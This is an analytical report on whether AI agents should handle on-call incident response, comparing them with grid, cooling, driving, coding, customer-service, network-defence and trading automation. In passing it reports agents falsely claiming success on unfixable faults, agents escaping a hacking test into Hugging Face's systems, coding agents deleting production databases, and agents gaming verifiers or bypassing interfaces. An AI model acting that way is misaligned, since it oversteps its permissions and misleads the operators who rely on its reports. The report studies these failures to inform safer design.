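A team can set permissions without resolving the dispute, because the remedy is the same either way. Google requires every agent to have its own identity, separate from its developer's, and to receive permissions only when it needs them. Under that rule, the agent would not have inherited an engineer's overly broad role. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, for both people and agents.

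### Whether agents should answer alerts first

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond first to every alert and page an engineer only when they meet something new. He says teams set their alert thresholds high because each false alarm may wake somebody up, so they ignore weak signals, such as a slight rise in response times, until these grow into outages. An agent's attention is less scarce than an engineer's, so a team could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty. The agent would dismiss the false alarms, investigate the rest, and either fix the fault or hand an engineer the evidence. For a fault in the code, it would write the correction and leave the engineer to accept or reject it.

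Tane is building a company on this idea, so he has a stake in it, but he recommends a cautious trial. A team gives an agent read access to its monitoring data, has it investigate the team's noisiest alert, and spends two weeks comparing the agent's conclusions with the engineers'.

Checks take an agent little effort, so it makes sense to have it watch far more signals, but this doesn't make acting on them any safer. Suppose an agent that may also make repairs runs 1,000 checks every five minutes, or 288,000 a day, and one in a thousand raises a false alarm. The agent then has 288 false alarms a day to dismiss. If it wrongly tries to repair something in 1% of them, it makes about three needless changes a day to a healthy system.

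Hochstein (2026) replies to Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and agents to repair many incidents, but he worries about complex incidents that the agents can't handle. Tane assumes that the agent will page somebody at that point, while Hochstein fears that it will attempt a repair, make things worse and try again. Engineers who then join would face the original problem, the effects of the failed repairs, and possibly an agent that is still making changes.

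Hochstein's reasoning comes from control theory. Ashby's law holds that a controller needs enough variety to match the variety of the states it has to control. An AI agent is complex enough to handle many kinds of failure, but that complexity also makes its behaviour hard for people to predict. Hochstein cites the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as disasters that complex control systems contributed to. He also points to the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which pursued their goal in a way that no reasonable colleague would have. Those agents were taking a hacking test, so the episode is better evidence that agents can surprise people than that an on-call agent would behave the same way.

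Tane and Hochstein largely agree about ordinary incidents. They differ over whether an agent can tell when an incident is beyond its abilities, and the existing tests support Hochstein's view. Agents often reported success on the database fault that no repair could fix, and those that missed the failing disk named other causes instead of reporting that they were unsure. The tests of Stratus suggested that failed repairs can also make a system harder to recover, which is what happens next in Hochstein's scenario.

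A team can adopt most of Tane's proposal without relying on the agent to judge its own limits. The team can let the agent investigate every alert, but have an engineer paged automatically after one failed repair, or immediately if many users are affected. A control like Google's Red Button would let engineers stop the agent so that its actions don't interfere with theirs.

Some companies have started with agents that work on software builds and tests, where a mistake does less harm than in production because it delays developers instead of reaching customers. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's builds and tests fail. In one case, an engineer learned at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests were not running, and the agent found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature that morning.

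### What an approval is worth

Requiring approval helps only if the reviewer rejects bad proposals. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are harmful. A careful reviewer might reject 40 of the harmful ones and 30 of the others, and so approve 93%. Someone who rejected 7% at random would have the same approval rate but stop only three or four of the harmful ones.

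A team can test whether its reviewers catch harmful proposals by occasionally inserting one that the system will refuse to carry out even if somebody approves it. If engineers approve half of these, requiring approval removes only half of the risk.

A hurried reviewer can catch only the errors that the approval request makes visible. In an example from Microsoft, the agent reports that a production application is slow because of high memory usage, proposes to restart it, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. An engineer can see at a glance whether this is the right application. But the request contains no evidence about memory, and the agents in the live tests often blamed memory for crashes that had another cause. To catch that error, the engineer would have to investigate, which would take up much of the time the agent saved.

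A quick approval is therefore mostly a check of the target and scope. That check is still useful if the request names the exact object and shows the result of a dry run, because the mistakes in UnderSpecBench were in target and scope. How much an engineer reviews also depends on the buttons. AWS's *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as examples of what an operator may see. A tired engineer who expects several more requests has a good reason to choose the broader one, and will then review less of what the agent does.

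Lack of practice also limits what a reviewer can do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. People lose skills they don't use, but an operator who has to take over needs more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong.

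Engineers can lose a lot of practice when an agent handles incidents. Eight engineers who share 20 incidents a month handle 2.5 each. If an agent resolves 18 of them, each engineer handles only one every four months, and it is one the agent could not resolve. Someone with so little practice is also worse at judging the agent's proposals.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially, and want engineers to design the limits on agents and the tests for them instead. Google may well need more of those design skills, but its plan for its hardest incidents still depends on manual ones. Its system hands an incident to an engineer whenever AI Operator can't find the cause, and the Red Button is meant for catastrophic outages, after which people have to repair the service themselves.

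A team can keep its engineers in practice by giving them a random share of the incidents that the agent could handle. If the engineers take four of the 18, each handles three incidents every four months instead of one. Some repairs will be slower, but the random assignment also lets the team compare the agent fairly with the engineers.

Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can do so faster or with more information than a person, the person can't check in real time that the decision is right. Practice doesn't solve this problem. An engineer who has 30 seconds to judge an agent's five-minute investigation is in that position. For repairs that can't wait, limits worked out in advance, such as the capacity check on a drain, protect a team more than a hurried approval does, and an engineer can study the agent's decision the next day.

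## How power grids, data-centre cooling and driving compare

The capacity check on a traffic drain works because simple arithmetic predicts the worst outcome. Engineers who automate physical systems can predict far more by calculation, and some of them gave software direct control years before anyone used a language model for on-call work. They face the same four problems as people who operate production systems: the controller sees only part of the system, past events affect the system's response, some damage is permanent, and nobody can rehearse everything. The seriousness of each problem varies widely between a power grid, a cooling plant and a car.

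### What grid operators can see

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to towns. The people in its control room have to match supply to demand from second to second and keep every line below the load at which it overheats. They don't have meters everywhere, and some meters are wrong. A program called a state estimator therefore looks for the state x (the strength of the voltage at every junction and the timing of its oscillation) that best fits all the readings z together. It does this by making the following sum as small as possible:

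Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here hᵢ(x) is what meter i should read in state x according to the laws of electricity, and σᵢ is that meter's typical error, so accurate meters count for more.

Suppose one line brings power into a junction and two lines carry it away. The meters show 100 megawatts arriving, and 62 and 41 leaving, which add up to 3 too many. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is 101 arriving, and 61 and 40 leaving. If the last meter had shown 14, the mismatch of 24 would be too large for ordinary error, and meters at the far ends of the lines could reveal which reading was wrong.

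Software telemetry allows few checks of this kind. A queue's length should equal the number of messages received minus the number processed, but no equation gives the number of log errors that a wrong database password should cause. An agent that reads a misleading log line usually can't calculate from its other readings that the line must be wrong.

Grid operators can still fail to see what is happening on their system. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint investigation by the two countries found that a regional operator's state estimator had not been working for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to switch them back on. An Ohio utility's alarm software had also failed without its operators knowing.

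### Surviving the loss of any one component

Grid operators follow a rule called N-1, which requires a grid with N components to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. Suppose two lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If they carry 70 each, both are within their limits, but losing one would put 140 on the other, which would then disconnect and leave the city without power. The rule therefore limits the two lines to a combined 100 megawatts.

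A program checks the rule by simulating the loss of each component in turn. A grid with 10,000 components needs 10,000 calculations, which computers can repeat throughout the day. Checking every pair of losses would take about 50 million calculations, so operators usually examine only the pairs they consider most likely or most dangerous.

Google runs the same calculation for one planned loss before a drain. The four-cell service in the earlier example breaks the N-1 rule at every daily peak, because the sudden loss of any cell would overload the other three. A team that ran the check continuously could learn about the problem before an incident.

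State also persists in a grid. A hot line takes minutes to cool, a power station can raise its output only gradually, and a line under maintenance may be unavailable for weeks. An operator can reverse most switching in seconds, but its consequences can take much longer to undo. Restarting a grid after a blackout can take hours or days because most power stations need outside electricity to start, and a replacement for a large burnt-out transformer may take more than a year to arrive.

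### Grid2Op and its competitions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It can't learn that way on a physical grid, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out, so the French transmission operator, RTE, developed a simulator called Grid2Op. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), Grid2Op models alternating-current power flow, the heat limits of lines, and limits on how quickly generators can change their output. After a line disconnects, the agent has to wait before reconnecting it. The simulator also includes disruptions such as maintenance and overloads caused by extreme weather.

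An agent in Grid2Op can adjust generation or change how lines connect at a substation to divert power from an overloaded line to others. The number of choices is large but countable. A substation with six connections, each of which can attach to either of two bars, has 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, but only 32 are distinct because swapping the two bars changes nothing.

RTE used the simulator for a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". The first ran for six weeks from May 2019. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), agents had to operate a grid for several simulated days in five-minute steps, and the organisers ranked them on ten secret scenarios. The grid was small, with 20 lines, 11 points of demand and 5 generators. The winning agent learned first by imitation, then by a form of reinforcement learning that estimates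 the long-term value of each action.

The 2020 competition had a much more complex grid and attracted over 300 participants. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot et al., 2021) describes its two main difficulties as unpredictable renewable energy and the unplanned loss of lines. The winners were experts in reinforcement learning who, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), knew nothing about power networks. Their success is good evidence that the simulator contains enough of a grid's rules for a program written by outsiders to learn them. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent would perform in a real control room, because the agent only had to handle what the simulator included. *RL2Grid* adds standard tasks and a version with safety constraints, but it too runs on the Grid2Op simulator.

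### Language-model agents on grids

More recent projects combine a language model with a program that solves the power-flow equations. *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents agents that detect overloads and voltage problems and plan repairs, and describes the system as an exploration rather than a finished product. *Grid-Mind* (2026) presents an agent with a narrower task, which is to read a written request to connect a new plant to the grid, extract the plant's location, capacity and type, and simulate the effect. The paper calls language-model agents for grid operations an early-stage field.

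GridDebugAgent, in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), comes closest to an on-call agent. It uses GPT-4o, an old model, and is allowed up to 50 steps to repair a simulated network. A rule-based program first classifies the failure, for example as a line carrying more than 100% of its rated load or a voltage more than 5% from its normal value. The agent then tries a repair and recalculates the power flow, and it can save snapshots of the network. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds that the voltage at two junctions is now too high, and lowers the generators' settings.

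An agent planning for a real power grid could try its plans on a model of the grid and send only the final one to the control room, so a failed attempt would not affect the grid itself. An on-call agent has no comparable model of its service and often learns what a repair does by carrying it out.

It is unclear whether any learned or language-model agent has acted on a real grid. GridDebugAgent and *Grid-Mind* use simulated networks, and *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes a system that helps control-room staff make decisions. Their results are therefore comparable to a test on a live cluster at best, and are weak evidence of how an agent would perform when meters are faulty and other people are also switching equipment.

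### Google's cooling controller

Data-centre cooling is the clearest early case of a learned controller that moved from giving advice to acting on a live system. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its software had reduced the company's data-centre cooling bill by 40%. The software recommended settings for equipment such as fans and pumps, and operators decided whether to use them. They found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the software could do it.

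In Gamble and Gao (2018), *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Google and DeepMind described a new version that controlled the equipment directly. It worked in a loop:

1. Every five minutes, the software in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
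3. The software discarded actions in which it had little confidence, as well as those that broke the operators' safety constraints, and chose the one that used the least energy.
4. The control system at the data centre checked that action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

If the software broke a constraint anyway, the plant switched to a neutral state. It did so gradually, because a sudden change of settings could itself have caused trouble. Operators could also return the plant to the ordinary rule-based controller at any time.

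Checking the constraints twice protects against an error in the cloud software or a corrupted instruction, but less well against a bad sensor. If both checks use a thermometer that reads five degrees too low, both may allow too little cooling.

The five-minute interval was practical because temperatures change slowly. Suppose a room warms by half a degree a minute when cooling falls short, and the servers can tolerate eight degrees more than usual. The controller then has 16 minutes to correct a mistake, enough time for three new sets of readings, while a database can lose a table in well under a second. Heat also has fewer lasting effects than a software failure, since a room that has cooled down mostly behaves as it did before, although overheating can permanently damage equipment.

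The controller also produced evidence much faster than an on-call agent can. At one site it made 288 decisions a day, or 8,640 in a 30-day month, each followed by a measured result. Successive decisions were similar, so they provided less evidence than 8,640 independent trials would, but a team with 20 incidents a month still learns far more slowly. Operators could also judge the earlier version's recommendations before the software took control.

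Energy savings rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Their graph shows only that the two rose together, so the weather or other changes at the plants may also have contributed. The 30% is lower than the 40% of 2016 partly because Google restricted direct control to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

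MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the software was managing cooling at several data centres by itself. It is unclear whether Google still uses it. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) treats the 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

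### How driving companies rehearse

A driverless car observes the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It can't see behind a parked van, and it sometimes loses sight of something it has already seen. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued one recall after a collision in which its car had followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of a car's surroundings change within a minute, so a mistake seldom affects the next junction, but nobody can undo an injury. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations.

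Developers rehearse by replaying recorded drives in a simulator with changes, such as a pedestrian who steps out a second earlier. Physics makes part of the simulation accurate. A car moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop. There is no such formula for whether another driver will make room. If a simulator only replays recorded traffic, the other cars repeat their recorded movements even when the simulated car is in their way, just as copied requests stay the same whatever an agent has done to a test cluster. Developers therefore add models of how people react, and errors in those models can make dangerous driving look safe.

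A company can also run its software in shadow mode while a person drives, and record where the software would have acted differently. As with on-call agents, the record doesn't show how the software's action would have turned out.

The last stage is gradual release. Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It operates in 15 US cities and had extended its driverless service to freeways in some of them.

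### Waymo's freeway recalls

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, both before and after a software update meant to prevent it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers the earlier events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures for the autumn.

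| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on the 3,871 recalled systems, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
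| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, with the remedy still in development |

Waymo said its software may have failed to recognize the construction zone in the spring incidents, or may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update addressed both possible causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the November incidents happened despite those corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. It is keeping all 4,488 vehicles off freeways as an interim measure.

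The 13 entries in April and May took place on only three days. Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next car to reach it probably will too. For the same reason, thousands of uneventful trips past one well-marked closure would have been weak evidence of how the cars would handle a different one. A company that puts the same agent on call for 50 services is likely to see the agent's mistakes cluster too.

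A system can have a good average record despite such failures. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That claim could be true even if the cars handle closed lanes badly, because closed lanes are a small part of driving. An agent can likewise have a high overall success rate and still handle some rare situations badly.

Another repair seems to have failed in a similar way. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. A federal inquiry is examining whether this worked, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times.

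### Stopping a car safely

When a driverless car can't continue, it usually falls back to stopping somewhere with a low risk of a crash. This helps only if the software detects that the car should stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Where the car stops also matters, since stopping in a freeway lane creates a new hazard.

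Stopping can also become unsafe when many cars do it at once. In December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests piled up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

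Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars, and each can handle four a minute, or 80 in total. If 60 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 40 a minute, so after ten minutes 400 cars are waiting and the next one will wait five minutes. The approval rules for on-call agents have the same weakness. A network failure that breaks many services at once can produce dozens of approval requests just when the engineers have the least time to read them.

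Some of the stopped robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, notes that clearing them might require moving certain cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Agents that each manage one service could have a similar problem if two services need each other to start.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after Waymo's robotaxis mishandled a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they would cope with an earthquake. Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages, so those outages had not revealed its limits.

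### Predictable effects and replaceable copies

A physical system's main advantage is that its laws stay the same when the equipment changes. A new power line obeys the same equations as the old one, so engineers can update a model of the grid by entering the new line's properties. A new software release can change any rule of the system, including how it responds to a restart. But software tests are more realistic than a grid simulator in one respect, because a test cluster can run the same program as production.

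Physical controllers also choose from a fixed set of actions. Google's cooling software could choose among billions of combinations of settings, but it couldn't add a new kind of action, so its designers could limit every setting in advance. An agent with a command line can write and run any program its permissions allow. A software team can restrict an agent to listed operations, as AWS does, but the agent may then lack an operation it needs for a repair, as Takayama's agent did when it could not restore a firewall rule.

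Software failures are easier to recover from than physical harm. A team can replace a broken server with an identical copy within minutes and restore lost records if a backup exists, but nobody can undo a car crash or a worker's injury. Operators can therefore accept a failure rate for server restarts that would be intolerable for steering a car. They should not accept that rate for software that controls equipment or holds records that someone's medical treatment depends on.

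### Whether a safe fallback state exists

A safe fallback is a state that a controller can reliably reach and in which waiting does little further harm. Google's cooling plants could return to their ordinary controller, and a car can usually pull over. A power grid can't simply stop, because that would cause a blackout. The N-1 rule gives grid operators something similar to a safe fallback, since a grid that meets the rule can survive one more failure without anyone acting. If that margin runs out, operators can still disconnect some customers to protect the rest.

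An online service in the middle of an outage may have no safe state to fall back on. Shutting it down would make the outage total, and leaving it alone would let the harm continue. In a retry storm, the service may never recover without intervention. Rolling back to the previous version might not be safe either, if the new version has already saved data in a format the old one can't read.

Stopping the agent is a much weaker safeguard in incident response than in data-centre cooling. When Google's operators switched off the cooling software, the pumps and fans still worked, so the ordinary controller could take over. An on-call agent usually starts work after the system has failed. If it gives up and pages an engineer, it can do no more damage, but the engineer takes over a service that is still down.

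A team can build a fallback in advance, such as a read-only mode for an online shop that displays products from a separate copy of the database but takes no orders. At 40 orders a minute, half an hour in this mode would delay or lose 1,200 orders, but it would stop a faulty program from corrupting more records. The copy has to be independent of the failing database, and the team has to practise the switch under full load. An agent could then have permission to enter read-only mode without approval, because a needless switch would only delay or lose orders until somebody reversed it.

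## How coding, customer service, network defence and trading compare

Agents that write code, serve customers, defend networks or trade shares all work in software, as on-call agents do, but they differ widely in what they can see, undo and rehearse. A coding agent can throw away its changes and start again, which the other three usually can't do.

### Repository coding

In SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents, the agent receives an open-source project's code and a bug report, and writes a fix. A program then runs the project's tests, and the fix passes if the tests that the bug had broken now succeed and the others still do. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to R&D World (2026), which compiled the figures from Anthropic's documents.

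A coding agent can fail and try again, because it can read all of the code, version control keeps every earlier version, and no user depends on the copy it is changing. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success and the tests reliably recognize a correct one, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). An on-call agent with the same 50% chance would make its failed attempts on a system that people are using, and each could change that system.

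The tests are not fully reliable either. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8% of all SWE-bench patches count as correct even though they fail the developers' test suite. In SWE-Marathon, another coding benchmark, agents got around the verifier in 10.2% of runs.

High scores also partly reflect the age of the test. *OSWorld 2.0*, a page of agent test results from the data company Snorkel AI, lists top scores of 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench and 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes to several files.

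Claude Fable 5.1 passed only 44% of Fu and colleagues' live repairs on average, while its predecessor scored 95.0% on coding. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as setting, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to work on a live system. But an operator who had seen only the coding score would have greatly overestimated how well the model would do on the live repairs.

Coding is low-risk only while the agent has no access to production. Coding agents deleted the databases of both PocketOS and SaaStr.

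### How τ-bench scores customer service

A customer-service agent changes real records, but usually through a few tools, such as those for cancelling orders and issuing refunds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates this work for an online shop and an airline. The shop has 1,000 orders, and its agent has seven tools that change records and eight that don't. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy.

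The score for a conversation is

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions $54.04 and $41.64.

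This method catches unnecessary changes, since any extra change makes the database differ from the correct one. It works because Yao and colleagues wrote every task to have a single correct outcome, whereas several repairs may end an incident. It can also miss a broken rule, because the database looks the same if the agent doesn't ask for a customer confirmation that the policy requires. AppWorld, a test with nine simulated apps, also checks the final state for both completion and unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

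Coding tests often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A customer gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, while pass@2 is 96%.

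GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts on the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, pass^8 would have been 2%, so the model seems to have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A team can use the same measure to find the incidents its agent handles reliably.

The tools enforce some of the rules, and others are only in the policy. For example, a tool rejects any payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. But the airline's booking tool relies on the agent to work out the number of paid bags from the policy, and the agent can get it wrong.

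The simulated database is much simpler than a production system. The same action on the same records always has the same result, and nobody else changes the records during the conversation. A later version, described in *MUA-RL* (2025), adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also change the system. This is closer to an incident where an engineer and an agent both make repairs.

Scores on the original tasks have risen considerably. Steel.dev, which collects published results, listed a best score of 88.2% in April 2026. The best agent completes roughly 37% of the newer banking tasks, based on the room for improvement reported by Sierra, the company behind τ-bench. Sierra also notes that some models take nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy, and that some models with lower scores are more consistent.

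Old results call for some caution. Princeton HAL withdrew one agent's scores from *TAU-bench Airline* in December 2025 because the examples given to the agent included test questions. It now publishes a cleaned set of airline tasks and rates agents on consistency, robustness and safety as well as accuracy (Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*).

### Computer use and OSWorld 2.0

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and operates ordinary programs, often with a mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the employer's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges, and asking the user about a discrepancy. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain.

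The researchers score the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the share of checkpoints that the agent satisfies, while the binary score, as Epoch AI explains, counts only tasks in which the agent satisfies all of them. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of a task's 27 checkpoints, its average partial score is 95%, but it completes the task only 25% of the time (0.95²⁷). Programs make most of the checks, and language models determine 11.5% of the total score.

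The best result in June 2026 was 20.6% on the binary score. Later results are much higher but hard to compare:

| Model | Who ran the test | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
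| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks | Not given | 72.6% |

Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same setting, with scores 13 points apart, and does not explain the difference. Steel.dev points out that a new release of the benchmark in August changed tasks and grading, which may be the reason. Current agents probably complete between 30% and 45% of the tasks.

The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* resemble those of on-call agents. In a purchasing task, new messages changed the budget and the approved vendors while agents were working, but the agents kept following the old rules. Agents also submitted forms without checking them. They spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

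The agents also caused side effects. One agent saw that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, and filled the disk. In about a third of their tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the user interface, for example by reading a program's internal data. To restrict a computer-use agent, an operator therefore has to limit its account's permissions, because hiding a button may not stop it.

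### Network defence

An agent that defends a network does almost the same work as an on-call agent. It reads logs and alerts, isolates or restores machines, and tries to keep services running. But it also faces an intruder who tries to stay hidden and adapts to what the agent does.

Intruders, unlike faulty disks, can learn to hide, which makes the absence of evidence much less informative. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder is on the network, and an alert fires for 90% of intruders and on 1% of ordinary days. A day without an alert lowers the probability of an intruder to 0.1%. If intruders learn to trigger the alert no more often than ordinary users do, a day without an alert leaves the probability at 1%.

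An attacker also makes average success rates misleading. If an agent handles 99.9% of situations correctly, random faults will seldom produce one of the other 0.1%, but an attacker can search for one and use it repeatedly.

Defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States began a series of competitions called the CAGE challenges in 2021. In the second, a program defended a simulated network of 13 machines against an attacker who started on a user's machine and tried to reach an important server. On each turn the defender could examine a machine, remove a malicious program, restore a machine from a clean copy, or set up a decoy. Removal failed if the attacker had taken full control of the machine. Restoring worked even then, but the defender lost one point because it interrupted users. The defender lost ten points for each turn in which the attacker disrupted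 the server. Restoring a machine to prevent one turn of disruption was therefore worthwhile if the chance of that disruption was above 10%.

The attackers followed fixed rules. One went straight for the server, and another explored the network first. The winning team, from Cardiff University, trained a separate defender for each and used the attacker's opening moves to choose which to run. That was a sensible way to win, but a real intruder could change tactics after the opening. The later challenges moved to a swarm of drones and then to a larger network with five defenders who could exchange only very short messages. These challenges are now mainly of historical interest, since most entrants trained programs by trial and error for one simulator.

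Newer defenders use language models, which can read logs from an unfamiliar network. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* estimates how an attack is proceeding, predicts the effect of each possible response, and revises its estimate if the next readings don't match its prediction. The researchers tested it on incident logs from earlier publications. The attacker in these logs can't react to the agent, so the test is weak evidence of how the agent would do against an attacker who can.

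A correct repair is less final in network defence. Restoring a machine from a clean copy removes the intruder's program, but the intruder can return if the original weakness is still there. The restore may also erase evidence and alert the intruder that the defender has noticed, and it cannot take back data the intruder has already copied.

### Knight Capital's faulty release

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to US stock exchanges in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

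The failure, which involved no AI agent, began with new code for a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code was meant to replace an unused function called Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. When orders with that setting arrived, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg.

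Power Peg originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the shares and never tested Power Peg again, so the eighth server kept sending orders without limit. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff had evidence of the fault before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The program that displayed Knight's positions fell behind during heavy trading.

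One attempted repair made the failure worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left Power Peg on all eight. The rollback failed because the old version was the faulty one, and because incoming orders still used a setting whose meaning had changed since Knight last used that version.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. The limit could have stopped the trading, but no program blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

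A trader can offset a trade but not erase it. If a program buys 1,000 shares by mistake at $10.10 and then sells them at $9.90, it no longer holds the shares but has lost $200. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices, though on the day of Knight Capital's trading error they did so for only a few stocks. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other traders also gained or lost money because Knight's orders moved prices.

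Trading is hard to rehearse because a firm can replay a past day's prices, but those prices won't respond to its orders. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so a replay would have badly underestimated the damage.

Ten months earlier, a Knight trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million because on Monday morning it was still using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test. Knight changed the system involved, but the SEC found that it had not broadly considered whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

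### Market-wide halts

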